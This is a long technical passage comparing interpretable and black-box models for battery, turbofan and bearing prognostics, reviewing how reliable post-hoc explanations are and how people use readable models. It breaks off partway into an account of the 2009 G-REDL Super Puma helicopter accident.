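The best-known case of a simple model performing about as well as more complex ones concerns batteries. In *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, Severson and colleagues (2019) cycled 124 lithium iron phosphate cells to the end of their lives, using 72 fast-charging schedules but discharging every cell in the same way. They aimed to predict a cell's cycle life, the number of cycles until its capacity falls below 80% of the nominal value, from its first 100 cycles. Capacity itself does not help that early, because most of the cells had a higher capacity at cycle 100 than at the start.

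The shape of the discharge curve does change, however. During a discharge from 3.6 to 2.0 V, the test equipment records the charge $Q(V)$ that the cell has delivered by the time its voltage has dropped to $V$. Severson and colleagues subtracted the curve of cycle 10 from that of cycle 100:

$$\Delta Q(V) = Q_{100}(V) - Q_{10}(V).$$

If the cell has hardly aged, the two curves nearly coincide and $\Delta Q$ is close to zero at every voltage. In a cell that will fail early, the curves have already separated, by more at some voltages than at others. The variance of $\Delta Q$ over the voltage range measures this unevenness. A straight-line fit between the logarithm of this variance and the logarithm of cycle life was enough for a useful prediction. The proposed mechanism is that the graphite electrode loses active material, which alters the voltage before it alters the capacity.

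Other groups then applied deep networks to the same cells. In *Statistical learning for accurate and interpretable battery lifetime prediction*, Attia, Severson and Witmer (2021) went back to simple models and compared them with networks they trained themselves. Attia and Severson had both worked on the 2019 study, so they had some stake in the simple models doing well. The table gives the RMSE in cycles on two sets of held-out cells. The first set comes from the same two runs of the experiment as the 41 training cells. The second comes from a run almost a year later, after the cells had aged slightly in storage.

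| Model | Same runs (43 cells) | Later run (40 cells) |
|---|---|---|
| Average life of the training cells | 399 | 511 |
| Line through the variance of $\Delta Q$ | 138 | 196 |
| Line through $\Delta Q$ at 2.913 V only | 118 | 214 |
| Six features from the discharge curves (2019) | 86 | 173 |
| Partial least squares on 100 points of $\Delta Q$ | 100 | 176 |
| Small fully connected network, same 100 points | 140 | 218 |
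| Convolutional network on all 100 cycles | 72 | 204 |

Partial least squares is a linear regression that first compresses overlapping inputs into a few combinations that closely follow cycle life. The convolutional network was the most accurate model on cells from the same runs, but it was less accurate than several linear models on the later run. Its training error was only 17 cycles, which suggests that it had partly memorised the 41 training cells. Holding out whole cells therefore isn't always enough, because cells from one run share that run's history.

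On the later run, the network was more accurate than any other model for most cells, but its predictions for two cells were off by more than 700 cycles each. Those two cells account for at least 59% of its squared error, and without them its RMSE would be roughly 134 cycles or less. Attia and colleagues point out that such errors are harder to understand in a network. An assessor who cares about rare large errors would prefer the linear model here, but a fleet operator who cares about the typical cell might not.

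Both the network and the one-number models were tuned imperfectly. Attia and colleagues trained the network without a validation set, to keep as many cells as possible for training, and picked its settings by watching the training error level off. For the one-number models, they tried 56 combinations of summary statistic and transformation and chose the best by its error on all three sets of cells, including both test sets. The network also benefited from an engineer's choice to subtract cycle 10 from the raw curves. Without that subtraction, its errors rose from 72 and 204 cycles to 129 and 313.

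The linear models are simple enough for an engineer to recompute every prediction by hand, but they are not fully understood. Partial least squares gives each voltage a weight, and three other regression methods gave similar weights. Between about 3.05 and 3.2 V, though, the weights have the opposite sign from the expected one, so a larger drop in capacity there raises the predicted life. Attia and colleagues suspect shifts in the phase changes of graphite but say that they can't precisely explain the pattern.

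### Other cells and other conditions

All 124 cells were the same commercial product, tested at 30 °C with an identical full discharge in every cycle. None of these conditions holds when people drive electric cars. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025), which describes a large network trained on many types of cell, lists ten factors that change how a cell ages, including the two electrodes, the electrolyte, the manufacturer and the temperature.

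The variance feature does carry over to some extent. According to Attia and colleagues, another group found that it correlates with cycle life in slowly discharged cells with a nickel manganese cobalt cathode. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (2025) predicts cycle life from 28 physics-based features. Half describe the cell's state at the first cycle and half describe how that state changes over the next 50 full cycles. The most important features depended on the temperature and the charging and discharging rates. A developer who gets a feature accepted under one set of conditions would therefore have to show that it works under others.

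*Chemistry-aware battery degradation prediction under simulated real-world cyclic protocols* (2025) reports that a random forest, an average of many decision trees, adapted better with automatically generated features than rival methods did with hand-designed ones. This is evidence against relying on hand-designed features across chemistries. But the study excluded 56 batteries that did not last the 50 cycles it needed as input, and these early failures are the most important ones for a warning system to detect.

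The widest benchmark so far is BatteryLife, which covers 990 batteries, 59 chemical systems and eight cell formats, according to *Large Models for Battery Prognostics and Health Management* (2026). Going by the review's description, its 18 methods are neural networks of several kinds, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing networks than for judging whether a linear model would be adequate.

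The choice of baseline can also make a new network look better. *HyBattNet* (2025) reports an RMSE of 181 cycles, compared with 214 for the 2019 model with the most features. That model did worse on the later run than the six-feature model in the table, which had an RMSE of 173 cycles. If the test cells are the same, the older and simpler model is still more accurate than the new network.

In *Domain knowledge-guided machine learning framework for state of health estimation*, Lanubile, Bosoni and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed discharge with a standard city driving cycle. They estimated capacity with a linear regression on physical quantities such as the energy a cell delivers between two voltages, and the largest errors were between 1.5% and 2.5%. They tested five cells and did not compare the regression with a black-box model. The best single indicator depends on repeating the same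 driving cycle, as they did in the test.

### Health estimates that improve with age

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, used the fast-charging cells again to estimate a battery's present state of health, its capacity as a share of the rated value. They held out whole batteries and removed every input derived from the target, such as capacity ratios and remaining life. Otherwise the model could receive the answer as an input, since the charge added up over a full discharge is the battery's capacity.

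Their estimator adds three components. The first is a simple ageing law,

$$C_1 = a\,e^{-bi} - d\,r,$$

where $i$ is the number of cycles so far, $r$ is the internal resistance, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ are fitted constants. The second is a small network that can only lower the estimate as cycles or resistance increase. The third is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, so that a person can plot the curves. It handles the remaining inputs without any constraint.

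Tan and colleagues also ran a consistency check. For each test record, they raised either the cycle count or the resistance by a quarter of a standard deviation, kept the other inputs fixed, and counted how often the estimated health went up.

| Model | RMSE (points of health) | Better health after more cycles | Better health after more resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIDE, all three components | 0.81 | 0% | 0% |
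| TIDE without the monotone component | 1.36 | 0% | 3% |
| CNN-BiGRU, a neural hybrid | 0.80 | 31% | 92% |
| CNN-BiLSTM, a neural hybrid | 0.85 | 27% | 37% |
| KAN alone | 3.18 | 0.3% | 3% |

TIDE was as accurate as the best network. The two hybrids had tiny errors but often responded to ageing in the wrong direction, so a low error on test batteries doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour when one input changes, for example because a resistance measurement drifts. The KAN alone had almost four times TIDE's error, even though every curve in it can be plotted. Most of TIDE's accuracy came from combining the ageing law with the unconstrained component.

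The 19.7% improvement in the paper's abstract is an average gain in $R^2$, the share of the variation that a model explains, over six baselines. The gain is 69% over the weak KAN, which raises the average, and 0.9% over the best hybrid.

The consistency check also favours TIDE over its competitors. In the full model, the two components for cycle count and resistance can only fall as these inputs rise, so the 0% follows almost directly from the design. The third component takes a rolling average of the resistance and the product of cycles and resistance, which the check holds fixed. In a real battery these would rise too, and the estimate could move either way. For the sequence networks, the check changes only the last time step, creating a sudden jump in resistance that may be rare in the training data. The 92% is a warning sign, but it does not mean that the network would report recovery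 in 92% of ageing batteries.

Tan and colleagues then fitted a short formula to TIDE's estimates. Its error was 1.29 points, the same as that of an ordinary LSTM network in their tests and better than formulas fitted to the two hybrids. With every input expressed in standard deviations from its average, it reads

$$\hat S = \sqrt{s\,(-0.008\,x - 0.020\,\bar r - 0.050) + \sqrt{0.901 - 0.074\,(c + \bar v)}},$$

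where $c$ is the cycle count, $\bar v$ the mean voltage, $s$ the variability of the voltage, $\bar r$ the recent average resistance and $x$ the product of cycles and resistance. For an average record the formula gives 97.4%, and one standard deviation more cycles lowers this to 95.4%.

The formula is short enough to check for errors, and it contains one. When the voltage varies less than average, $s$ is negative and the minus signs in the bracket cancel, so a higher resistance raises the estimate. With $s = -1$ and the other inputs at their averages, the estimate is 99.9%, and it rises to 100.9% if the recent resistance goes up by one standard deviation. The paper does not report the consistency check for the formula. A reader can find this error by hand, which would be impossible with the 21,000 parameters of the CNN-BiGRU, but the fitting procedure did nothing to prevent it.

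### Turbofans: naming the worn component first

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named states, called concepts, and then predicts the final answer from them. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Forest, Rombach and Fink, 2024; published in *Information Fusion*, December 2025) applies this kind of model to N-CMAPSS engines. The concepts are whether the fan, high-pressure compressor, high-pressure turbine and low-pressure turbine have each worn beyond a fixed threshold. A single linear layer then predicts remaining useful life from these concepts.

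All the models used the same convolutional network to process the sensor data, so this comparison is fairer than most. The models trained on six engines from each of four files and were tested on the remaining four engines in each file, for a total of 16 test engines with one worn component each. The table shows the average RMSE in cycles before and after an inspector confirms which component has worn.

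| Model | What passes through the bottleneck | RMSE | After inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean concepts | Yes or no for each component | 12.50 | 13.59 |
| Fuzzy concepts | A value from 0 to 1 for each component | 8.08 | 10.87 |
| Hybrid | Fuzzy values plus unnamed numbers | 6.65 | 6.39 |
| Concept embedding | 16 numbers for each component | 6.15 | 5.96 |
| Plain network | No bottleneck | 6.79 | – |
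| Network that also names the fault | No bottleneck | 6.27 | – |

The Boolean model is the only one whose last step a person can follow in full. On an engine with one fault, it can return little more than two values, one before it flags the component and one after, so it can't count down to failure. It was less accurate than the plain network on all 16 engines.

In the concept embedding model, each component has two vectors of 16 numbers, one for the worn state and one for the healthy state. The network calculates a probability that the component has worn and mixes the two vectors in that proportion. Only the probability has a clear meaning. Forest and colleagues report that this model can match or beat black-box networks. Its error was 0.64 cycles lower than the plain network's on average, but it was lower on only nine of the 16 engines. A paired calculation from their results for each engine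 gives a 95% interval for this advantage of about −0.4 to 1.7 cycles, so the two models are indistinguishable on this evidence. In a second test, in which some engines had two worn turbines, the embedding model's error was 6.37 cycles and the plain network's was 6.41.

The model also needed very few labels. When Forest and colleagues reduced the number of named components from four to one, the fan, the embedding and hybrid models still predicted remaining life well. This could help airlines, which rarely know the exact condition of each component. But on an engine whose low-pressure turbine was wearing out, the fan's probability stayed near zero, as it should, and the vector for "healthy fan" carried the information about remaining life. The result is less reassuring because the accurate estimate did not depend on the named state.

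The fuzzy model had no other way to represent that information, so it encoded it in the concept itself, which researchers call concept leakage. On the same engine, its fan value rose steadily from 0 to 0.5 although the fan was healthy. A mechanic who trusted the display would have begun to suspect the fan.

If the model flags a component and an inspector confirms the wear, the operator sets the concept to "worn" for the rest of the engine's life. This lowered the embedding model's error by 3% but raised that of the two simplest models, because their single number per component had also tracked the passage of time. The concepts were right about 96% of the time with single faults and about 84% when both turbines could wear, where the model mostly identified only the more worn one. The unconstrained network with an extra output for identifying faults was about as accurate, at 96% and 85%. Forcing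 the prediction through the concepts thus did little for either task, but it lets an inspector correct the estimate.

### Turbofans: a formula for overall wear

Researchers at Delft University of Technology tried to make the network itself small enough to write down. Moradi, Komninos and Zarouchas (2025), in *Constructing explainable health indicators for aircraft engines*, built a network whose neurons can multiply and divide inputs as well as add them. During training, an extra penalty pushes each weight towards −1, 0 or 1. A weight of 0 drops a sensor, and in a multiplying neuron a weight of −1 divides by it. For C-MAPSS engines with one type of failure, the trained network reduces to

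$$\text{HI} = -0.14\,X_5X_{15} + X_8 - X_9 - X_{10} - X_{14} - 0.2,$$

where HI is the health indicator and each $X$ is a smoothed and rescaled sensor reading.

The scores measure the quality of the indicator, not the error of a RUL estimate. Each score is the sum of three values between 0 and 1, so a perfect indicator scores 3. The values measure how monotonic the indicator is, how similar its curves are across engines, and how close its values at failure are across engines.

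| Indicator | One failure type | Two failure types |
|---|---|---|
| Delft network | 2.95 | 2.86 |
| Principal component analysis | 2.94 | 2.57 |
| Formula from genetic programming | 2.93 | 2.52 |
| Best single sensor | 2.91 | 2.91 |

On the dataset with two failure types, the best single sensor outperformed the network. On the dataset with one, the network led by 0.04, but this lead is doubtful because Moradi and colleagues apparently chose the training settings on the test engines. The highest scores in their search for the best settings, 2.95 for smoothed data and 2.74 for raw data, are the same as the reported scores on the 20 test engines. They reused those settings on the dataset with two failure types without a new search, so that result is more reliable.

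The study includes no deep black-box model, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using the short formula. Its results suggest that this benchmark may be too easy to reveal differences between methods. One smoothed temperature or pressure reading is already close to a perfect indicator, and Moradi and colleagues call deep networks unnecessary for the first dataset. The formula is also less informative than it looks. When a second failure type is added, it changes from a sum into a single product of five sensor readings divided by two others, and the paper doesn't explain why the physics of the same engine model should change in this way.

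### Bearings: a lost comparison and a stricter test

*An Explainable Deep Learning-based Prognostic Model for Rotating Machinery* (Lee, Azarian and Pecht, 2020) is an older study often given as a reason for believing in a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. It uses data from bearings that the organisers of a 2012 competition ran to failure at three combinations of speed and load. Lee and colleagues grouped the vibration spectrum into bands that get wider at higher frequencies, which reduced 1,281 values per sensor to 88. One small network compressed the bands into four features, and another estimated remaining life from those features.

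To find out what the four features mean, they changed one at a time and looked at which frequencies the first network then reconstructed. Feature 1 responded to the fault frequency of the outer race and to multiples of the fault frequencies of the inner race and the balls. The RUL estimate depended most on this feature, so a technician could link the estimate to bearing damage, though not to a specific part.

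On two test bearings, the interpretable model's RMSE was 1,821 and 4,742 seconds, compared with 43 and 720 seconds for a convolutional network on the raw signals. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence of a trade-off between performance and interpretability, but the two models were trained very differently. The network's figures came from another group's paper. That group had trained two separate networks for two patterns of wear, each on a single bearing at the same speed and load as the test bearings, while the interpretable model had to cover all three operating conditions. The interpretable model also had an unfair advantage, because its first network was trained on spectra from the test bearings, though without their remaining lives. A linear regression on the four features did about as well as the interpretable model's second network, so the features or the small amount of data probably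 limited its accuracy.

In a stricter test, Vieira and colleagues found no general advantage for deep networks, although they studied diagnosis and not the prediction of remaining life. They compared deep and shallow models on four bearing datasets and kept all recordings of each bearing in either the training set or the test set. Which kind of model did better depended heavily on the dataset, and the number of different bearings in the training data was decisive for good results on new bearings. The comparison is weak evidence of how much performance is lost by requiring an interpretable model, because shallow models aren't always readable. A random forest with hundreds of trees, for example, is too complex for a person to follow.

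### The comparisons side by side

Values in the table are RMSE (lower is better), except in the last row, which gives a score (higher is better). Only the first three rows compare a readable or partly readable model with a black box on the same held-out units.

| Study | Data | Readable model | Black box | Held-out units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attia and colleagues | 124 fast-charged cells, cycle life | 100 and 176 cycles | 72 and 204 cycles | 43 cells from the training runs, 40 from a later run |
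| Tan and colleagues | 140 fast-charged cells, present health | 0.81 points (1.29 for the formula) | 0.80 points | 15% of the cells |
| Forest and colleagues | Simulated turbofans, remaining life | 6.15 cycles (12.50 with Boolean concepts) | 6.79 cycles | 16 engines |
| Lee and colleagues | Competition bearings, remaining life | 1,821 and 4,742 s | 43 and 720 s | Two bearings, whose spectra had partly trained the readable model; network figures from another paper |
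| Moradi and colleagues | Simulated turbofans, indicator score out of 3 | 2.95 and 2.86 | none | 20 engines per dataset, apparently also used for choosing settings in the first |

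## Tests of explanations and of the people who use them

A developer can add a post-hoc explanation to a black-box model, hoping that a reviewer can then check the model almost as well as an interpretable one. This works only if the explanation accurately describes what the network uses and if people who can see how a model works catch more of its errors, and experiments give reason to doubt both conditions.

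### How a Shapley attribution works

SHAP, the method in the Scania study, divides the network's output among the parts of its input. It uses Shapley values, a way from game theory to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players.

Suppose a network estimates from a vibration recording that a bearing's outer race has a 90% probability of being pitted. Its average output over many recordings is 30%, and a Shapley attribution divides the 60-point difference among parts of the recording. In the simplest case, the software cuts the recording into two halves, A and B. It keeps A, fills B with vibration from other recordings, and averages the network's outputs. If this gives 50% and keeping only B gives 40%, A adds 20 points without B and 50 with it, so its Shapley value is the average, 35. B adds 10 points without A and 40 with it, so its value is 25, and the two values sum to 60.

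For a recording with $d$ parts, the value of part $i$ is

$$\psi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{s!\,(d-s-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of the other parts, $s$ is the number of parts in $S$, and $v(S)$ is the average output when the software keeps only those parts. The weights average over every order in which the parts could join. Each extra part doubles the number of sets, and 20 parts already give about a million, so for long recordings the software estimates the sum from a sample.

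In the example, an engineer learns that the first half of the recording mattered more than the second, which is useless for diagnosis. A finer division would mark individual moments, perhaps when balls strike the pit, but the timing of the strikes depends on when the recording started, and noise often hides them. An engineer recognises a pit by how often the strikes repeat and the frequency at which the metal rings.

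### Moving the explanation to fault frequencies

*CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes Shapley values for frequencies. The method first measures the vibration power at each frequency in a short sliding window. A second Fourier transform then finds how fast the power at each frequency rises and falls. The resulting map has two axes, the carrier frequency at which the metal rings and the modulation frequency at which the ringing repeats. A pit in the outer race might appear at a carrier frequency of 3.4 kHz and a modulation frequency of 108 Hz.

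SHAP then replaces parts of this map instead of moments in time. An inverse transform turns each altered map back into a vibration signal, so the network needs no changes.

They first tested the method on simulated signals whose components they had chosen:

| Rings at | Repeats at | Present in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kHz | 50 Hz | all three classes |
| random, 1 to 4 kHz | random, 20 to 200 Hz | healthy only |
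| 2.5 kHz | 100 Hz | fault 1 only |
| 3.5 kHz | 125 Hz | fault 2 only |

Each class had 5,000 samples, with noise about as strong as the signal. A convolutional network classified 99.98% of the test samples correctly. CS-SHAP gave the shared component no weight and counted the 2.5 kHz component in favour of fault 1 and against the other classes. It attributed the healthy classification mainly to the absence of both fault components. These attributions match how Chen and colleagues built the data. Time-domain SHAP highlighted moments that gave them no useful information.

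The agreement is encouraging but limited. Chen and colleagues judged it by looking at the maps for one sample per class, and they acknowledge that checks of explanations often rely on subjective human judgement. The network could also have reached this accuracy without using every difference between the classes. They never trained a network on a misleading cue, so the test can't show whether CS-SHAP would expose one.

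Their test on real bearings may contain such a cue. On the Case Western Reserve data, the network classified bearings as healthy largely because of a steady vibration at 360 Hz, twelve times the shaft speed. Chen and colleagues state that the bearing has 12 rolling elements, which would link this vibration to the bearing. But the fault frequencies they list for the inner and outer races, 162.45 and 107.55 Hz, add up to 270 Hz, nine times the shaft speed, so the bearing has nine rolling elements. The 360 Hz vibration may come from the motor or the test rig. If so, the explanation correctly identified what the network relied on, but a check against the bearing's geometry was needed to show that the network had learned something unhelpful.

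### Networks that recognise the bearing

The network in that test scored 100%, but Chen and colleagues had split short pieces of the same recordings at random between training and testing. Vieira and colleagues ran leakage tests to measure how much a network can gain when the same bearings appear in both training and testing. The table gives their results on the Paderborn data. Each score in it is the probability that a network ranks a recording with a given fault above one without it, so guessing gives 50%.

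| Network input | New recordings of training bearings | Unseen bearings |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vibration | 98.6% | 54% |
| Spectrum | 100% | 61% |
| Envelope spectrum | 100% | 77% |

On raw vibration, the network was almost perfect on the bearings used in training but little better than guessing on a new one. Using the envelope spectrum, which shows fault frequencies more clearly, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On the Case Western data, a network trained on a single recording per fault type made no errors on the same bearings at other loads.

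Vieira and colleagues also reviewed 18 papers on bearing diagnosis from 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not describe its split. In seventeen of them, a network could therefore have scored well by recognising individual bearings.

If a network has learned to recognize individual bearings instead of damage, a faithful explanation should highlight whatever identifies the bearing. The problem could still be hard to spot, because the identifying feature may be a resonance at a few kilohertz, which looks like a plausible sign of damage. Testing the network on unseen bearings reveals the problem more reliably than reading its explanations.

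### Scoring explanations of remaining-life networks

Researchers have scored explanations of remaining-life predictions without knowing the correct explanation. They test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that the highlighted inputs drive the output, and whether it is stable, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations.

Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, compared five explanation methods on a convolutional network with 1.5 million weights that predicts the remaining life of simulated N-CMAPSS engines. Besides SHAP, they tested LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs around one input, and Grad-CAM, which measures how strongly regions of one network layer influence the output. The table gives three of their eight scores, averaged over 256 samples not used in training.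 "Zeros" and "noise" replace the inputs that SHAP and LIME remove.

| Method | Same input, same explanation | Stability | Effect of removing top inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.000 | 0.653 | 0.741 |
| LIME, zeros | 1.000 | 0.554 | 0.835 |
| LIME, noise | 0.008 | 0.131 | 0.582 |
| SHAP, zeros | 1.000 | 0.226 | 0.800 |
| SHAP, noise | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.581 |

With noise as the replacement, SHAP never gave the same explanation twice for the same input, so an accident investigator could not recover an earlier explanation unless the developer had stored it. SHAP's stability was low even when zeros were the replacement. The two methods not in the table, saliency maps and layer-wise relevance propagation, had stability scores close to zero.

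Grad-CAM scored best on five of the eight measures. However, Solís-Martín and colleagues tried it with many settings and on every convolutional layer and reported the best result, so its lead is probably somewhat inflated.

Stability is also easy to misread, as *Do RUL explanations hold up?* shows for networks trained on the older C-MAPSS engines. It compares three explanation methods on 40 test engines. Integrated gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each input as the input moves from zero to its real value. Occlusion blanks out small patches of the input and records how the output changes. Attention uses the weights a transformer gives to different time steps.

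Integrated gradients, occlusion and attention were all almost unaffected by 5% noise, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the explanations before and after. They differed in faithfulness. Blanking the fifth of the input cells that each method ranked highest changed the estimated remaining life by about 36 cycles for integrated gradients and 35 for occlusion, but only 13 for attention. So an explanation can be very stable and still point to inputs that matter little. The attention figure comes from a different network, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison also does not include blanking random cells, so it is unclear how much of the 35-cycle change would occur whichever cells were blanked.

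The most awkward result for an approval is that retraining changed the explanations. Two LSTMs trained on the same data from different random starts gave explanations whose agreement was only 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. The networks may rely on different sensors, as the Rashomon effect would suggest, or the explanation methods may be imprecise. Either way, an assessor who has reviewed the explanations of one version can't assume that they hold for the next.

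Rengasamy, Rothwell and Figueredo (2020) note in *Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems* that methods for ranking inputs do not necessarily agree. On synthetic data where they knew the true ranking, combining several methods reduced the error by 15%, but the error grew with the number of inputs.

### Explanations that only look right

Some studies accept an explanation because it looks sensible. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) applies relevance heatmaps to a network trained on the XJTU-SY bearings. The maps mostly highlight peaks and fluctuations in the signal, and the paper concludes that the model relies on physically relevant features. An engineer would also notice peaks, so the heatmaps alone are weak support for that conclusion. Removing the peaks and measuring the change in the estimate,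 as Nagaswetha and Pathak did with a frequency band, would be better evidence.

Written explanations have the same weakness. In *Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026), a language model compares an engine with similar past engines, estimates its remaining life and writes a rationale. The researchers inspected some of the rationales and found them broadly consistent with the plotted curves, but a rationale can fit the curves without reflecting how the model reached its estimate. The estimates were also less accurate than those of specialised models.

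A more promising idea is to have the network output something an engineer can check. The network in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) diagnoses a bearing fault and predicts its characteristic frequency. Software then compares the prediction with the frequency calculated from the bearing's geometry and shaft speed. On the Paderborn data, 79% of the fault diagnoses had a predicted frequency within 5 Hz of the calculated one, and only 0.03% of these matching diagnoses were wrong.

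The check works while the machine is running and doesn't require knowing the true fault. But the input segments are too short for the network to time the repeated strikes. According to the paper, the network presumably infers the frequency from the shape of the signal, which also depends on the fault type and speed. If the network misclassified a fault, it could then also output the frequency that matches the wrong class. The check can only detect disagreement between the two outputs, so it would miss this error.

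### A readable model and its mistakes

Even a perfectly faithful explanation helps only if people use it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this most directly in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

Some participants saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

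In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. Those who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had unusual layouts. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prices for both were far too high.

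People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were clearly better at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the coefficients corrected the inflated price less than those who did not. On the two-bathroom apartment, people who saw the coefficients made larger errors, and people with no model did best.

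A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices showed the same pattern. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the clear model disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, some saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with the clear model again corrected its mistakes less when they saw no warning, but the researchers found no significant difference when the warning was shown.

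Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. Similarly, a mechanic who sees each reading next to its limit may confirm that every value is acceptable but fail to notice that the vibration readings are suspiciously low because an accelerometer is loose.

The experiments were limited to laypeople who earned up to $2.50 and worked on one type of task with one kind of model. Even so, the result contradicts the assumption that a readable model automatically helps people catch its errors.

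### Experts and maintenance staff

Other trials suggest that explanations can increase trust in a model whether or not the model is right. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues in which more than 1,500 people received recommendations from a model. Those who also saw explanations were more likely to accept the recommendations, including wrong ones. The review also cites a study of 36 people with varied expertise who used an automated machine-learning system. Only the machine-learning experts gained a better understanding of how the system learned.

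People sometimes notice a poor explanation. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports a study of 327 participants in which explanations that did not match the model reduced trust in a moderately accurate system, while faithful ones did not.

In *How do I fool you?* (2019), researchers asked 41 domain experts whether they would trust a black-box model enough to deploy it. The experts found the model untrustworthy when they saw how it really worked, but two of the researchers' three explanations led them to trust it. Their answers depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. The parallel in prognostics would be an explanation that lists the outer-race frequency but omits a test-rig vibration that the model also uses.

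None of these trials recruited mechanics or plant operators. The closest work comes from Idaho National Laboratory, which develops explainable models for US nuclear plants, where maintenance has long been labour-intensive. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) covers the technology, and *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) covers its evaluation. The researchers expect AI to make worn equipment easier to diagnose. Plant staff would be good participants for a version of the apartment experiment that used pumps and motors, because they know what an unusual machine looks like.

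### What an approval can expect of a reviewer

Some approvals will rely on people to catch the model's errors, and EASA asks in its drafts for explanations that suit them. Defenders of human review can reply that certification has little in common with an online survey, because an assessor has weeks rather than the few minutes participants had, knows the machine, and can ask for further tests.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' own work supports this reply. They designed the unusual apartments by reading the model's coefficients and noticing the high value it put on extra bathrooms. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. A good assessor does the same with a readable model before approval. Rudin's team likewise found errors in New York's grid data by reading its own models.

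Time and training help people less when they judge post-hoc explanations. The 41 experts had no time limit, and misleading explanations still persuaded them. An assessor can do better by testing the explanation, for example by deleting the inputs it highlights to see whether the model's output changes, but this requires access to the model and the data.

The reply also does not cover the mechanic who reads the display every day after approval. The mechanic has a few minutes, sees mostly routine cases, and has to notice the rare one in which the model is wrong. That situation is much closer to the apartment experiment. Software can warn that a reading is unusual, and the mechanic can record a judgement before seeing the model's estimate. Both remedies worked in that experiment, and they would suit a black box as well as a readable model.

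If an applicant relies on a reviewer to reduce the miss rate, the reviewer's performance needs evidence, just as a sensor's does. If a wear model misses 10% of damaged bearings, a reviewer who catches 80% of those misses lowers the rate to 2%. Demonstrating the 80% catch rate takes 14 independent errors, all of them caught, the same number as for the inverter monitor's 80% coverage. Unlike a test of the model, this test needs no new failures, because testers can plant errors in stored recordings, for example by weakening the signal as a loose sensor would. They could also give half of the reviewers a readable model and the other half a black box, and measure which group finds more of the errors.

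## Records from machines in service

Helicopters that carry oil workers over the North Sea have had vibration monitoring since the early 1990s, longer than almost any other machines monitored with indicators built from gear and bearing physics. The UK Civil Aviation Authority wrote in *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) that it believes this monitoring contributed significantly to a fall in the accident rate. No control group exists to test that belief, because the UK made such systems compulsory on larger passenger helicopters in 1999. Successes are also hard to count, because when an alert leads a workshop to replace a worn gear, the record usually stays in the operator's files, while an accident gets a public investigation. Two of these investigations, seven years apart, concern the same part in nearly identical gearboxes.

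### The part and its monitors

The main gearbox of a Super Puma helicopter slows the engines' rotation to rotor speed. In its last two stages, planet gears roll between a central gear and a fixed outer ring. The second of these stages has eight planet gears, each on a roller bearing. The inside of each gear is also the outer race of its bearing, so a crack that starts as bearing damage can split the gear. If that happens, the gearbox can jam and the rotor can come off.

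Two systems monitor these parts. Accelerometers on the outside of the gearbox supply the signal for the condition indicators, and magnetic chip detectors catch steel that breaks off a pitted race, a process called spalling. The manufacturer, Eurocopter (now Airbus Helicopters), relied mainly on the chip detectors to find damage in planet bearings, because bearing vibration is weak and fades with distance, and planet bearings travel around the gearbox among louder meshing gears. According to the vibration system's training notes, a sensor more than one race diameter from a bearing was less likely to pick up a useful signal.

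### G-REDL, 2009: a warning that engineers misread

On 1 April 2009, a second-stage planet gear broke from fatigue in G-REDL, a Super Puma helicopter flying from the Miller oil platform to Aberdeen. The main rotor separated and all 16 people on board died. The official UK investigation, *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011), reconstructed what the helicopter's monitors had recorded.

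The helicopter had 18 accelerometers, one of which covered both planet stages. The system calculated 98 indicators for the gears and bearings of these stages, but only 18 had alert limits, and none of those 18 concerned a bearing. Many of the bearing indicators were also wrong. The software finds a bearing's fault pattern from the speed of each part relative to the drive shaft, and it used incorrect speed ratios for all the planet-stage bearings. The first-stage bearing analysis also used a sensor that the manufacturer had moved to another gearbox. These errors were discovered only during the investigation. An engineer with the gearbox drawings could have checked the ratios beforehand, but evidently nobody did. The main advantage of a physical indicator is that such checks are possible.

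The chip detector did respond:

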